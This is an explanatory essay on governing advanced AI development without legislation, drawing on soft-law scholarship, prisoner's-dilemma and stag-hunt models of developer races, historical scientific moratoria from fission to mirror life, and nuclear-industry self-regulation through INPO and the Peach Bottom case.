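# Governing the development of advanced AI without legislation: norms, codes and voluntary coordination

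## Ways to govern AI development without legislation

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Some definitions are stricter. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reserves the term for systems that equal the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build AGI. They are also frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. Their decisions about what to train, how long to test it and when to release it can affect many people who have no say in those decisions.

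Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, observed in *Regulating Machine Learning* (2023) that most governance of AI still rested on rules that no government enforces directly. He had explained why in *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). AI cuts across industries and the remits of government agencies, and some of its risks fall under no agency. It also changes faster than agencies can write rules, and governments that compete with one another hesitate to burden a promising industry. He concluded that comprehensive regulation was some way off. This proved right for the United States but less so for the European Union, which adopted its AI Act in 2024.

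Organizations can adopt and revise private arrangements quickly, try several at once, and apply them across borders. But *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation*, a report from the think tank Brookings, acknowledges that technical standards can take years to write. It also argues that regulation is better suited to uses such as self-driving cars, where failures can be fatal and products develop slowly enough for rule-makers to keep up.

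### Norms, codes, standards and promises

A norm is a shared expectation about conduct, which need not be written down. People uphold it by approving of those who meet it and disapproving of those who don't. A code is a written set of rules that members of an industry or profession agree to follow.

Standards are usually narrower and more technical. A committee of engineers agrees on how a thing should work or how to measure it, and manufacturers adopt the result because customers want it or because their products have to work together. For example, the IEEE, a professional society of engineers, wrote the specification for Wi-Fi, and a separate alliance certifies the products that meet it. By 2019 the IEEE was preparing fourteen AI standards, on subjects such as algorithmic bias and fail-safe design.

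A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes without a statute requiring it. In self-regulation, an industry sets rules and applies them to its own members, so someone is responsible for checking compliance.

Lawyers use "soft law" as an umbrella term for all these kinds of written expectations. Marchant defines it as expectations "not directly enforceable by government". Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, extend the term to any mechanism that steers AI towards ethically desirable goals, so an insurer's conditions for cover count as soft law. Marchant instead treats the insurer as an enforcer of soft law. His usage seems more helpful because it separates the rule from the party who imposes consequences for breaking it, and either can be missing.

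Statute differs from voluntary governance in that a public authority can punish a company for breaking a rule the company never agreed to, although the distinction is less clear in practice. An industry association can expel a member, but the expelled firm can stay in business unless a law forbids it.

Voluntary standards can have legal effect when a law relies on them. The EU, for example, has asked three European standards bodies to write standards for its AI Act. A company's public promises can have legal effect too. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices, and Marchant argues that this power could extend to a company that chooses to commit publicly to a code and then ignores it. In a lawsuit over an injury, a company's disregard of a recognised voluntary standard could also serve as evidence that it failed to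 take reasonable care.

Soft law sometimes "hardens" into regulation once experience has shown which rules work. Wallach and colleagues point to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which was not binding when the United Nations adopted it. Marchant saw an early sign of hardening in AI when California endorsed the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which AI researchers and other experts had agreed on at a 2017 conference. This is weak evidence, because California endorsed them through a resolution of support that does not oblige developers to do anything.

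### Who can act, and what they can withhold

Marchant considers unenforceability the critical weakness of soft law. Only well-meaning firms comply, and some firms sign up just to look responsible. He proposes indirect enforcement, in which a party that already has leverage over a developer makes compliance a condition of something the developer wants. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, lists the tools available to each party, which it calls levers.

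Developers have the most direct ways to govern AI development without legislation. They decide whether to release a model, in what form and to whom. They can share information that outsiders lack, such as test results and accident records. They can also lend engineers to one another or agree to monitor each other. Marchant suggests that a committee of directors or a separate ethics committee within the company could check that staff follow whichever code the company has adopted. However, the company would control how independent that committee is.

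Researchers can refuse to work on a project, walk out or resign. They also control much of scientific publication. Journals can require certain safeguards before publishing a paper, and conferences can ask authors to assess the possible harms of their work. Universities can make compliance part of annual staff evaluations, or extend the remit of the committees that already review hazardous biology to include AI. These measures affect academics, whose careers depend on publishing, more than company scientists.

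Funders, investors and insurers can also put financial pressure on AI developers. Public and charitable funders can make following a code of conduct a condition of a grant. Investors can decline to invest and, where they hold enough votes, remove a chief executive. Insurers can refuse liability cover to a company without a proper risk-management programme, as Marchant notes some insurers did with nanotechnology.

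Suppliers and customers can influence AI developers through contracts. A business customer can demand certification before it buys. A supplier can refuse to sell, which matters in AI because few firms make some of the necessary equipment. *Advanced AI Governance* lists the Dutch company ASML as the only producer of the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to make advanced chips. The largest cloud-computing providers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) could in principle set conditions too, but they also develop AI, so they have a stake in the rules they would enforce.

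Campaigners, journalists and others in civil society can damage or improve a developer's reputation through investigations, open letters, boycotts and rankings of how well companies keep their promises.

Governments can influence AI companies without passing laws. They can invite companies to make public commitments, or buy only from those that follow a code, and they can warn that they will legislate if the results disappoint. The European Commission did something like this in 2018, when it proposed no new rules for AI but offered guidelines and said it would review the law if necessary. The threat of legislation can work even if it is never carried out. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that industries sometimes regulate themselves to pre-empt government regulation.

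Much of Marchant's account describes what these parties could do, but there are reasons to doubt that they will. An insurer or a customer has to be able to tell whether a developer has complied, and Marchant admits that most AI codes are too general for that. A company that promises little, or promises it vaguely, has little to fear from a Federal Trade Commission deception case. The number of codes is another obstacle, because an enforcer must first pick one. According to Brookings, one inventory held more than 150 sets of AI guidelines by June 2020. Marchant and Wendell Wallach have proposed a coordinating committee to compare the codes and find the gaps, though Marchant leaves open who would pay for it and who would sit on it.

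### Two developers and the temptation to rush

Companies in most industries have an incentive to make safe products because customers prefer them, courts award damages and regulators impose fines. Askell and colleagues argue that these incentives are all weaker in AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a large enough disaster would exceed anything the company could pay. Competition weakens the incentives further, because making a model safe takes time and the first company to market may gain an advantage.

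For example, two developers, A and B, are each close to releasing a similar model. Each can be careful and finish its safety tests, or rush and cut them short. The illustrative numbers below represent how good each outcome is for a developer, counting money, reputation and whatever else it cares about. If both are careful, each gets 3. If both rush, each gets 1, since neither gains a lead and both sell a riskier product. If only one rushes, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

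If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by rushing. So A does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both rush and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the same four numbers for rival powers deciding whether to race for AGI, and warn readers to rely only on the order of the numbers.

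Trust does not solve the problem in this version. Let *q* be A's estimate of the probability that B will be careful. A's expected payoff is 3*q* from being careful and 4*q* + (1 − *q*) = 3*q* + 1 from rushing. A therefore expects 1 more from rushing, even if A is certain that B will be careful.

A penalty of 2 for rushing, imposed with probability *p*, lowers the expected value of rushing by 2*p*. The penalty could be a lost contract, cancelled insurance or a fine. If B is careful, A can expect 4 − 2*p* from rushing and 3 from care. If B rushes, A can expect 1 − 2*p* from rushing and 0 from care. In both cases, care is the better choice if *p* is greater than one half.

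The threshold of one half depends on the numbers in this example. In general, the penalty multiplied by its probability has to exceed what a developer gains by rushing, which is 1 here. A penalty of 10 would need a probability of just over a tenth, while a penalty smaller than 1 would not be enough even if it were certain.

The penalty has to apply to both developers. If only A signs a code that imposes it, A will be careful and get 0, while B will rush and get 4. B is then a free rider, a party that gains from others' restraint without restraining itself. A may well foresee this and decline to sign.

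In the next example there is no penalty, but if one or both developers rush, accidents lower each developer's result by 2. A rushed model might, for instance, fail so badly that customers desert the whole industry. Two careful developers still get 3 each. If only one rushes, it gets 4 − 2 = 2 and its careful rival gets 0 − 2 = −2. If both rush, each gets 1 − 2 = −1. The table gives A's result first.

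| Choices | Basic case | Penalty of 2 with probability *p* | Shared accident cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A rushes, B is careful | 4, 0 | 4 − 2*p*, 0 | 2, −2 |
| A is careful, B rushes | 0, 4 | 0, 4 − 2*p* | −2, 2 |
| Both rush | 1, 1 | 1 − 2*p*, 1 − 2*p* | −1, −1 |

If B is careful, A's best reply is now to be careful too, since 3 beats 2. If B rushes, A's best reply is to rush, since −1 beats −2. Neither developer wants to exploit the other any more, and each would be careful if it were assured that the other would be, so trust now matters. If *q* is the probability A assigns to B being careful, care is worth 5*q* − 2 to A and rushing is worth 3*q* − 1. A will therefore be careful as soon as it thinks B is more likely than not to be careful.

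This situation is usually called a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. Askell and colleagues consider it easier to solve than the prisoner's dilemma. Any change that would solve the dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, and some changes help only in the stag hunt. Letting outsiders inspect the safety tests is plausibly one of these, because a developer that can show it is careful gives its rival a reason to be careful too.

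The problem in this version arises because an accident also harms a developer that was careful. If it harmed only the developer that rushed, a careful rival would still have a payoff of 0, and being careful would always be the better choice, just as it is when a penalty is certain.

It is debatable which version describes real developers. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses gloomier payoffs, in which two unsafe players each earn 2 in a round and two safe players each earn only 1. Mutual safety yields more over the whole game only when the accumulated risk from unsafe play can exceed about 13 per cent. A developer who thinks the risk is smaller than that would see no dilemma in such a game and no point in mutual restraint. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic scenarios for testing AI systems, treats races for capability as prisoner's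 dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. A company could easily face both at once.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first to build AGI would dominate the rest, because rivals close behind could steal the model or catch up by other means. They therefore lower the reward for racing alone from 4 to 3, which means racing gains nothing against an opponent who holds back. Their argument is mainly about states, and in 2025 they denied that a race to AGI was under way. Askell and colleagues similarly concede that companies entering a market late often do better than pioneers.

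Real developers also interact repeatedly, so a firm that stops cooperating this year can expect retaliation next year. This makes cooperation easier than a single-round model suggests. Askell and colleagues add that very rapid progress would remove this advantage, since one lead might then decide the contest. They also simplify the choice by giving developers only two options. In practice, developers can take more or less care, which the formal models of an AI race published since 2013 allow for. A company can also cut corners unintentionally, and a rival may mistake the lapse for a betrayal and start to rush in response.

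## Scientists who paused their own research, 1939 to 2026

Physicists and biologists faced versions of this problem long before AI companies did. On at least five occasions since 1939, researchers have tried to hold back their own work or its publication because they thought it dangerous. Most of these attempts involved a moratorium, an agreed, temporary stop to a kind of research.

### Nuclear fission

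Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, began to worry about nuclear explosives in 1933, five years before anyone discovered that uranium nuclei can split. He reasoned that if a nucleus struck by one neutron gave off two, each of those could strike another nucleus, and the chain reaction would release enormous energy. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart, describes Szilard's 1935 proposal that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, which it was at the time, and found secrecy alien to science.

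News of fission reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. Physicists needed to know whether a splitting uranium nucleus releases neutrons, and how many. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, doubted that a chain reaction would work and answered Szilard's plea for secrecy with "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie), whose group in Paris was studying the same question, and said he would cable if the New York physicists agreed to withhold results. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later without mentioning secrecy. When no cable came, the French group concluded that Szilard had probably dropped the idea, and in March it reported that fission releases neutrons.

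Fermi and Szilard had by then found the same thing. German troops had just invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, and Fermi reluctantly asked the *Physical Review* to delay the Columbia papers. On 31 March Szilard's circle cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Authors would still send their papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Szilard thought this would eventually persuade Joliot to join, since a group that kept publishing would reveal its own results without seeing anyone else's.

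Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts, and a group in Washington promised to withhold its results. Joliot refused because he believed in open science and feared that a rival would publish first and cost his group the money it needed to develop nuclear power. His group also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. Weart suggests that a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have been more persuasive.

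The French group misjudged the competition as well. A news agency had reported the Washington group's work in February, and the French took this to mean that the secret was out. But the Washington physicists had seen only delayed neutrons, a side effect too weak to sustain a chain reaction. The French also assumed that laboratories everywhere were working on the problem, but only one other group, at Columbia, was doing a similar experiment.

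Columbia then published too. A second French paper, on 22 April, put the number of neutrons released per fission at between three and four. It prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and both countries began official research into nuclear energy.

Physicists in America began keeping results secret a year later, in a piecemeal way. Szilard held back his own paper on reactor design. At the request of a senior colleague at Columbia, Fermi withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and would therefore suit a reactor. German scientists later concluded that carbon was unsuitable and tried to use deuterium instead, but never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the carbon result could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

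In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published a description of the first step towards making plutonium, having missed its connection with fission. Other scientists protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was already setting up a review system through a committee of the National Research Council. He asked journal editors to send him papers related to fission before printing them. His committee cleared harmless papers for publication and circulated sensitive ones among a limited number of scientists. Authors whose papers were withheld could expect later publication, with the original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. Within weeks American fission research had disappeared from the journals, without any government involvement.

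Breit had advantages that Szilard had lacked, including an official position and the cooperation of the editors. He was also writing as France fell, when even scientists who had opposed secrecy felt they were practically at war. The arrangement stopped publication but not research, and American scientists used some of the withheld findings to build the atomic bomb.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to combine genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, with other DNA. He also planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned to object, and Berg postponed that step after consulting other colleagues. But according to Time's *Doomsday*, some other scientists were soon requesting materials for the same kind of tumour-virus experiment.

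*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. The first would give antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, to bacteria that lacked it. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria or other cells. The paper asked scientists only to think carefully before inserting other animal DNA into bacteria. It also asked the National Institutes of Health, the American government's medical research agency, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. The eleven signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

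Berg and Singer state in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that all scientists observed the moratorium. Both had helped to organise the response, and the 1974 letter set up no inspections, so it is safer to say that nobody has documented a breach. There is direct evidence that some scientists took the moratorium seriously. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, stopped an experiment of the first type that he had already begun and sent hundreds of copies of his pledge to colleagues.

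The international meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre that later gave its name to the Asilomar AI Principles. About 150 scientists attended, some 60 from outside the United States. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist based in Britain, persuaded many that they could reduce the risk by weakening the organisms they used as well as sealing the laboratory.

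*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the resulting method for matching containment to risk. A scientist first estimated how dangerous the new organism could be, mainly from the source of the DNA and what it might do in its new host. The estimate placed the experiment in one of four classes, each with its own physical containment. The scientist then added biological containment by using bacteria and DNA carriers that would struggle to survive or spread outside the laboratory.

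| Estimated risk | Example | Physical containment | Bacteria and DNA carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection | Existing ones |
| Low | DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes, with no sign of added danger | Also restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, and safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols | Existing ones until safer ones are ready |
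| Moderate | Unsorted DNA from mammals, which might contain hidden viruses | Also gloves, filtered vacuum lines and air pressure that keeps air from flowing out | Ones with limited ability to grow outside the laboratory |
| High | Organisms that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Also air locks, showers, and treatment of exhaust air and waste | Rigorously tested ones that grow only in the laboratory |

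Some experiments remained off limits because no available containment seemed adequate. They included copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products. Scientists were to revise the classes as they learned more. Those who could show that a weakened strain was safer might be allowed to use a less elaborate laboratory, which gave them a reason to develop such strains.

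According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), several scientists at the Asilomar meeting thought the proposed rules excessive, and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, wanted to end the moratorium without them. On the last evening, a panel of lawyers explained how courts and regulators might treat a laboratory accident. Fredrickson believes this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The next morning, only four or five people voted against the provisional statement.

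### From a norm to a condition of grants

An NIH advisory committee met the day after the Asilomar conference and adopted the conference statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. On 23 June 1976, NIH announced permanent guidelines for its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976). These guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations.

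The guidelines set levels of physical and biological containment for each experiment. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, with the air locks and showers used for the most dangerous pathogens. Biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that EK1 allowed the standard K-12 laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 required a weakened form of which only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 required animal feeding tests to confirm this.

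NIH paid for most recombinant DNA research and could withdraw funding from anyone who broke its guidelines. The two developers in the earlier example had no such penalty. Other federal agencies soon applied the guidelines to the researchers they funded.

The NIH guidelines did not cover privately funded research, but Johnson (1982) reports in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that most industries chose to comply anyway. Congress considered but did not pass bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have created federal powers over recombinant DNA research, and a 1980 bill that would have required people outside the guidelines to notify the government of their work. The National Library of Medicine says that no state or local proposal became law either, but Johnson, writing at the time, records that several states and local governments did adopt rules. Companies therefore faced some legal pressure,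 which makes it hard to know how far their compliance was voluntary.

NIH began to loosen its guidelines in December 1978, when it reissued them with a procedure for regular revision. By then scientists had better evidence about the E. coli strain K-12, and those at a 1977 conference had dismissed the fear that it could easily become an epidemic pathogen. NIH lowered the requirements for much of the work with K-12 in January 1980 and exempted research with it in July 1981. About 80 per cent of recombinant DNA studies used this strain.

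In 1981 two scientists went further and proposed making the guidelines voluntary, with no penalty for ignoring them. One was David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter and helped organise Asilomar. The advisory committee rejected the proposal and in February 1982 voted 17 to 3 for a version that relaxed the requirements but kept them compulsory and enforceable at institutions with NIH funding.

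Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that scientists had carried out millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented hazard to public health. That record supports the decision to relax the rules. It is less useful for judging whether the caution of 1974 was reasonable, because nobody had that evidence at the time.

### Who was missing from Asilomar

Critics have long objected that the Asilomar scientists defined the problem narrowly and then settled it among themselves. Berg chose the final list of participants, mainly for their expertise. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they filed nothing until the conference ended. Science for the People, a group that included molecular biologists, sent an open letter urging that the moratorium continue until the public could take part in the decision. The participants never formally discussed the letter, and the agenda did not cover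 the ethics of engineering plants, animals and humans.

Berg and Singer reply that they left these subjects out deliberately, because there was too little time, the applications were speculative, and possible harm to public health was more urgent. They also credit the scientists' openness with encouraging public debate, which produced support for a measured approach and helped avoid restrictive national legislation.

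The reply is fairly convincing on the agenda, because a meeting of three and a half days could hardly have settled the ethics of human genetic engineering as well. But it does not explain why only scientists should have decided how much risk was acceptable. Laboratory staff and people living nearby would have borne part of that risk, and two of the lawyers at Asilomar told the scientists that the public would insist on a say. Disputes over laboratories followed in several towns. In December 1978, more than two years after the first guidelines took effect, the government added fourteen members to the NIH committee, six of them from outside biology. In a March 1977 interview quoted in the magazine Distillations, Berg said that speaking out had been right at the time but that he did not know whether he would do it again.

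### Bird flu

The next well-known pause came after the experiments that raised concern had already been done. In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as humans do. H5N1 had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, though it rarely spread from person to person. An American government advisory board recommended that the journals remove important details from both groups' papers.

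In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers wrote to *Science* and *Nature* to announce a 60-day pause on making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and on experiments with the strains that already spread between ferrets. They said they wanted time to explain the benefits of the research and let governments and others discuss the risks. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured extending the pause and eventually publishing the two papers in full. The advisory board changed its position in March after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared by the end of June.

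The pause lasted about a year. Forty researchers ended it in January 2013, arguing that several countries had reviewed their safety rules. They told colleagues not to restart work where governments had yet to decide, including any work funded by the United States. The American health department issued its conditions for funding the following month. As with recombinant DNA, a government funder took over from the researchers. After a series of accidents in federal laboratories, the United States stopped funding certain experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses in October 2014, and did not lift that pause until December 2017.

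### Edited embryos

By 2015, CRISPR, a cheap and precise method of cutting DNA, had made it plausible that someone would edit a human embryo and start a pregnancy with it. The change could then pass to later generations. That December, the American, British and Chinese academies convened a summit in Washington, chaired by David Baltimore. The organisers supported laboratory research but declared that clinical use would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that the proposed use was appropriate. They did not say how to measure this agreement or who would decide that it existed.

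In November 2018, on the eve of the second summit, in Hong Kong, journalists revealed that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, had gone ahead and edited embryos to make children resistant to HIV, and that twin girls had been born. A third child was born later. He had kept the project from the public, but several scientists abroad had known of his plans. Some had advised him against them, but none had raised a public alarm. Baltimore called the affair a failure of self-regulation by scientists.

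The organisers of the Hong Kong summit condemned He Jiankui's work, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. Chinese guidelines had prohibited implanting edited embryos since 2003 but carried little threat of punishment, and China later made it a crime. In March 2019, Berg and seventeen other scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a fixed period in which no country would allow clinical use of heritable gene editing. After that, a country could proceed only if it gave public notice, consulted other nations and established that its own society broadly agreed. Governments did not jointly adopt the plan, although many already prohibited the practice.

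### Mirror life

In December 2024 Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, and 37 colleagues published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which did not yet exist. Many biological molecules can take a left-handed or a right-handed form, and living things use only one form of each. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids, for example. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every such molecule. Immune systems, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check, might fail to recognise it, so it could cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants and prove impossible to eradicate.

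The scientists estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody create one unless strong new evidence showed it to be safe, and that funders refuse to support attempts. Some of them had a stake in the work they wanted to stop. Adamala, for example, had been trying to build a mirror cell and gave up the project.

In 2025 scientists, funders and policy specialists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss where restrictions should begin. Mirror-image proteins could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell. A mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, is a harder case because it could make those drugs cheaply but would also be a step towards making a mirror organism. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in Hangzhou works on mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* that fear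 of organisms that remain a distant prospect should not halt this research. Suppliers could also check who orders the mirror-image ingredients, much as DNA suppliers screen their customers. Nobody can yet build a mirror organism, so the norm has not faced a serious test.

### Why some pauses held

| Case | Laboratories able to do the work | Dependence on one funder | Visibility of a breach | Cost of waiting |
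|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939–40 | Very few | Low | High, because publication was the breach | Credit for discoveries, and money for nuclear power |
| Recombinant DNA, from 1974 | Many, in over a dozen countries | High in the United States | Low until someone published | Months of delay in a promising field |
| Bird flu, 2012–13 | Few | High, since NIH supported both main groups | Low until someone published | Delay to research meant to help prepare for a pandemic |
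| Edited embryos, from 2015 | Many | Low | Low until a birth became known | Small for most families, who can screen embryos instead |
| Mirror life, from 2024 | None yet | Low | Probably high, because the work would take years | Small while chemists can make the useful molecules |

Szilard's plan to withhold fission results failed even though it involved only a few laboratories, while recombinant DNA researchers in many countries kept to their 1974 moratorium. One reason may be how much damage a single defection could do. Once Joliot had published, Germany could read his results, so withholding results in New York protected much less. If one biologist had broken the moratorium, everyone else's restraint would still have reduced the number of risky experiments. Mirror bacteria resemble fission in this respect, because a single escape might be enough to cause the harm researchers fear.

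Control of research funding cannot fully explain the 1974 moratorium, which began before NIH had attached any conditions to its grants. That control mattered more later, when scientists had become less afraid and some wanted to drop the penalties. Nobody had comparable control over He Jiankui, who had raised his own funds, according to Chinese investigators.

His case also shows that colleagues who know about a breach can do little if they have nowhere obvious to report it. Joliot's decision was public at once, but the other physicists had no way to penalise him. Breit's system worked better, partly because editors could stop a paper before it was published.

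The biologists of 1974 gave up relatively little by waiting, because a meeting was due within months and no company yet had a recombinant product to sell. Waiting could set back fission researchers, especially those without an established reputation. Szilard suggested paying young physicists extra to make up for the papers they could not publish, and Breit promised them credit later. Waiting may now be getting harder for those working on embryo editing. In 2025 two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced research intended to make heritable editing safe enough to use, and their investors stand to lose money if the wait continues indefinitely.

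## Nuclear and chemical companies that policed themselves after accidents, 1979 to 2013

A company that holds back risks losing customers to a rival, a risk the biologists of 1974 did not face. Two American industries nevertheless tried to police themselves after a disaster at one company damaged the reputation of the rest. Nuclear power companies created their own inspectorate in 1979, the year of the accident at Three Mile Island. Chemical manufacturers adopted a code of conduct in 1989, five years after a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. The nuclear inspectorate has a good reputation among scholars, but the chemical code does not seem to have reduced pollution in its first decade.

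### Inspection by other nuclear companies

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. A valve had stuck open in much the same way at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

Later that year the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to circulate reports of mishaps, set training standards and inspect plants. All of them joined. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), drew on more than a hundred interviews and credited INPO with a large part in transforming an industry whose safety practices had been appalling. The title refers to the risk the companies shared, since a second serious accident at any plant could have turned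 the public against them all.

Austin (1988), a letter from the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to the government regulator, includes INPO documents that show how an evaluation worked. INPO staff and specialists on loan from other nuclear companies watched people at work and compared what they saw with written objectives. One objective required managers to monitor and improve the plant's activities. In December 1985 the team found Peach Bottom's managers too remote from daily work, and recommended that they observe operators often and follow up on faults. INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent extracts to the chief executive before the closing meeting, where the team presented its findings. INPO also gave each plant an overall rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and made extra visits to plants that did badly.

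INPO kept its reports and ratings confidential, which encouraged plant staff to be frank but left the public unable to judge either the plants or INPO. The chief executives did see one another's ratings at INPO's private annual meeting, where an executive with a bad plant had to face the people whose businesses it endangered. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), count such embarrassment as an informal means of coercion, even in private.

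Insurance added some financial pressure. As a condition of cover, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the power companies owned, asked to see every INPO report on Peach Bottom's reactors. (A specialised insurer of this sort is also what Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes for AI developers.)

INPO could not close a reactor or, unlike the self-regulator of American stockbrokers, fine a company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, could do both. Under their *Memorandum of Agreement*, INPO and the NRC exchanged safety information, and the NRC remained legally responsible for regulation.

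### Peach Bottom

In December 1984, INPO found that performance at Peach Bottom was declining and told the two top executives of Philadelphia Electric, which owned the plant. A year later it rated the plant 5. In April 1986 Pate met both executives privately to complain about a recent mistake with the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. Operators at other plants had made similar mistakes, but Philadelphia Electric had not trained its own operators to avoid them. The plant's rating improved to 4 that autumn but worsened to 5 again a year later.

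The regulator, the NRC, had no more success at first. It fined the company $200,000 in June 1986 after a series of operator errors, and its chairman raised the problem privately with the chief executive that November.

In late 1986 Philadelphia Electric hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The engineers complained to the company's managers about what they saw and, when nothing improved, went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because of reports that operators were sleeping on duty.

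The company then interviewed staff and contractors, who made worse allegations, including that everyone in the control room had once been asleep and that operators had played video games and fought with rubber bands. Philadelphia Electric told the NRC that the problems lay mainly at the plant. Pate disagreed. In August 1987 he told a committee of the board that the company's recovery plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that the improvements would probably not last because headquarters had not changed how it managed its reactors. In December the company refused INPO's request to see the interviews, and gave way only after Pate insisted.

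On 11 January 1988 Pate made his case in a confidential letter to the committee's chairman. He called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", but held top management responsible for it. The company had removed operators, supervisors and the plant manager, but nobody at headquarters appeared to have faced any consequences. Pate asked the company to send copies of the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the heads of the NRC, and supplied a copy for every director. When Austin forwarded it to the NRC for the company, he said it raised no substantive new issues but accepted that senior management was fully responsible. By September the company had a new chief executive, Joseph Paquette (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, 1988). The reactors restarted in 1989.

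INPO identified the trouble early and correctly, but the executives were able to discount its ratings for more than two years. King and Lenox write that INPO twice shared its assessments with the NRC, which in one case then ordered a shutdown. At Peach Bottom, however, the shutdown came nine months before Pate's letter. INPO's main contribution was to press the directors to examine the company's management as well as the plant. The change of chief executive suggests that this worked, although the shutdown and the NRC's own criticism would also have pushed the directors to make that change.

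Pate also objected to some of the outside monitors the company planned to add, because he thought they would weaken the managers in charge. He believed the General Electric engineers had probably made the operators behave worse. That may be true, but without those engineers the NRC might not have found out about the operators' behavior.

### Whether reactors became safer

American reactors became more reliable. By the industry's own count, a typical reactor shut down automatically and unexpectedly about seven times a year in 1980 and fewer than twice a year by 1990. Reactors produced about 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66 per cent in 1990 and 88 per cent in 2000. No core at an American nuclear power station has melted since Three Mile Island.

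INPO is only one possible cause. The NRC imposed many new requirements after the accident, companies bought simulators to train their operators, and engineers fixed early faults in plants that were then fairly new. Owners also had a commercial motive to keep reactors running, because an idle reactor earns nothing. Unexpected shutdowns are also an imperfect measure of safety, since a plant could have few of them and still be vulnerable to a rare, severe accident.

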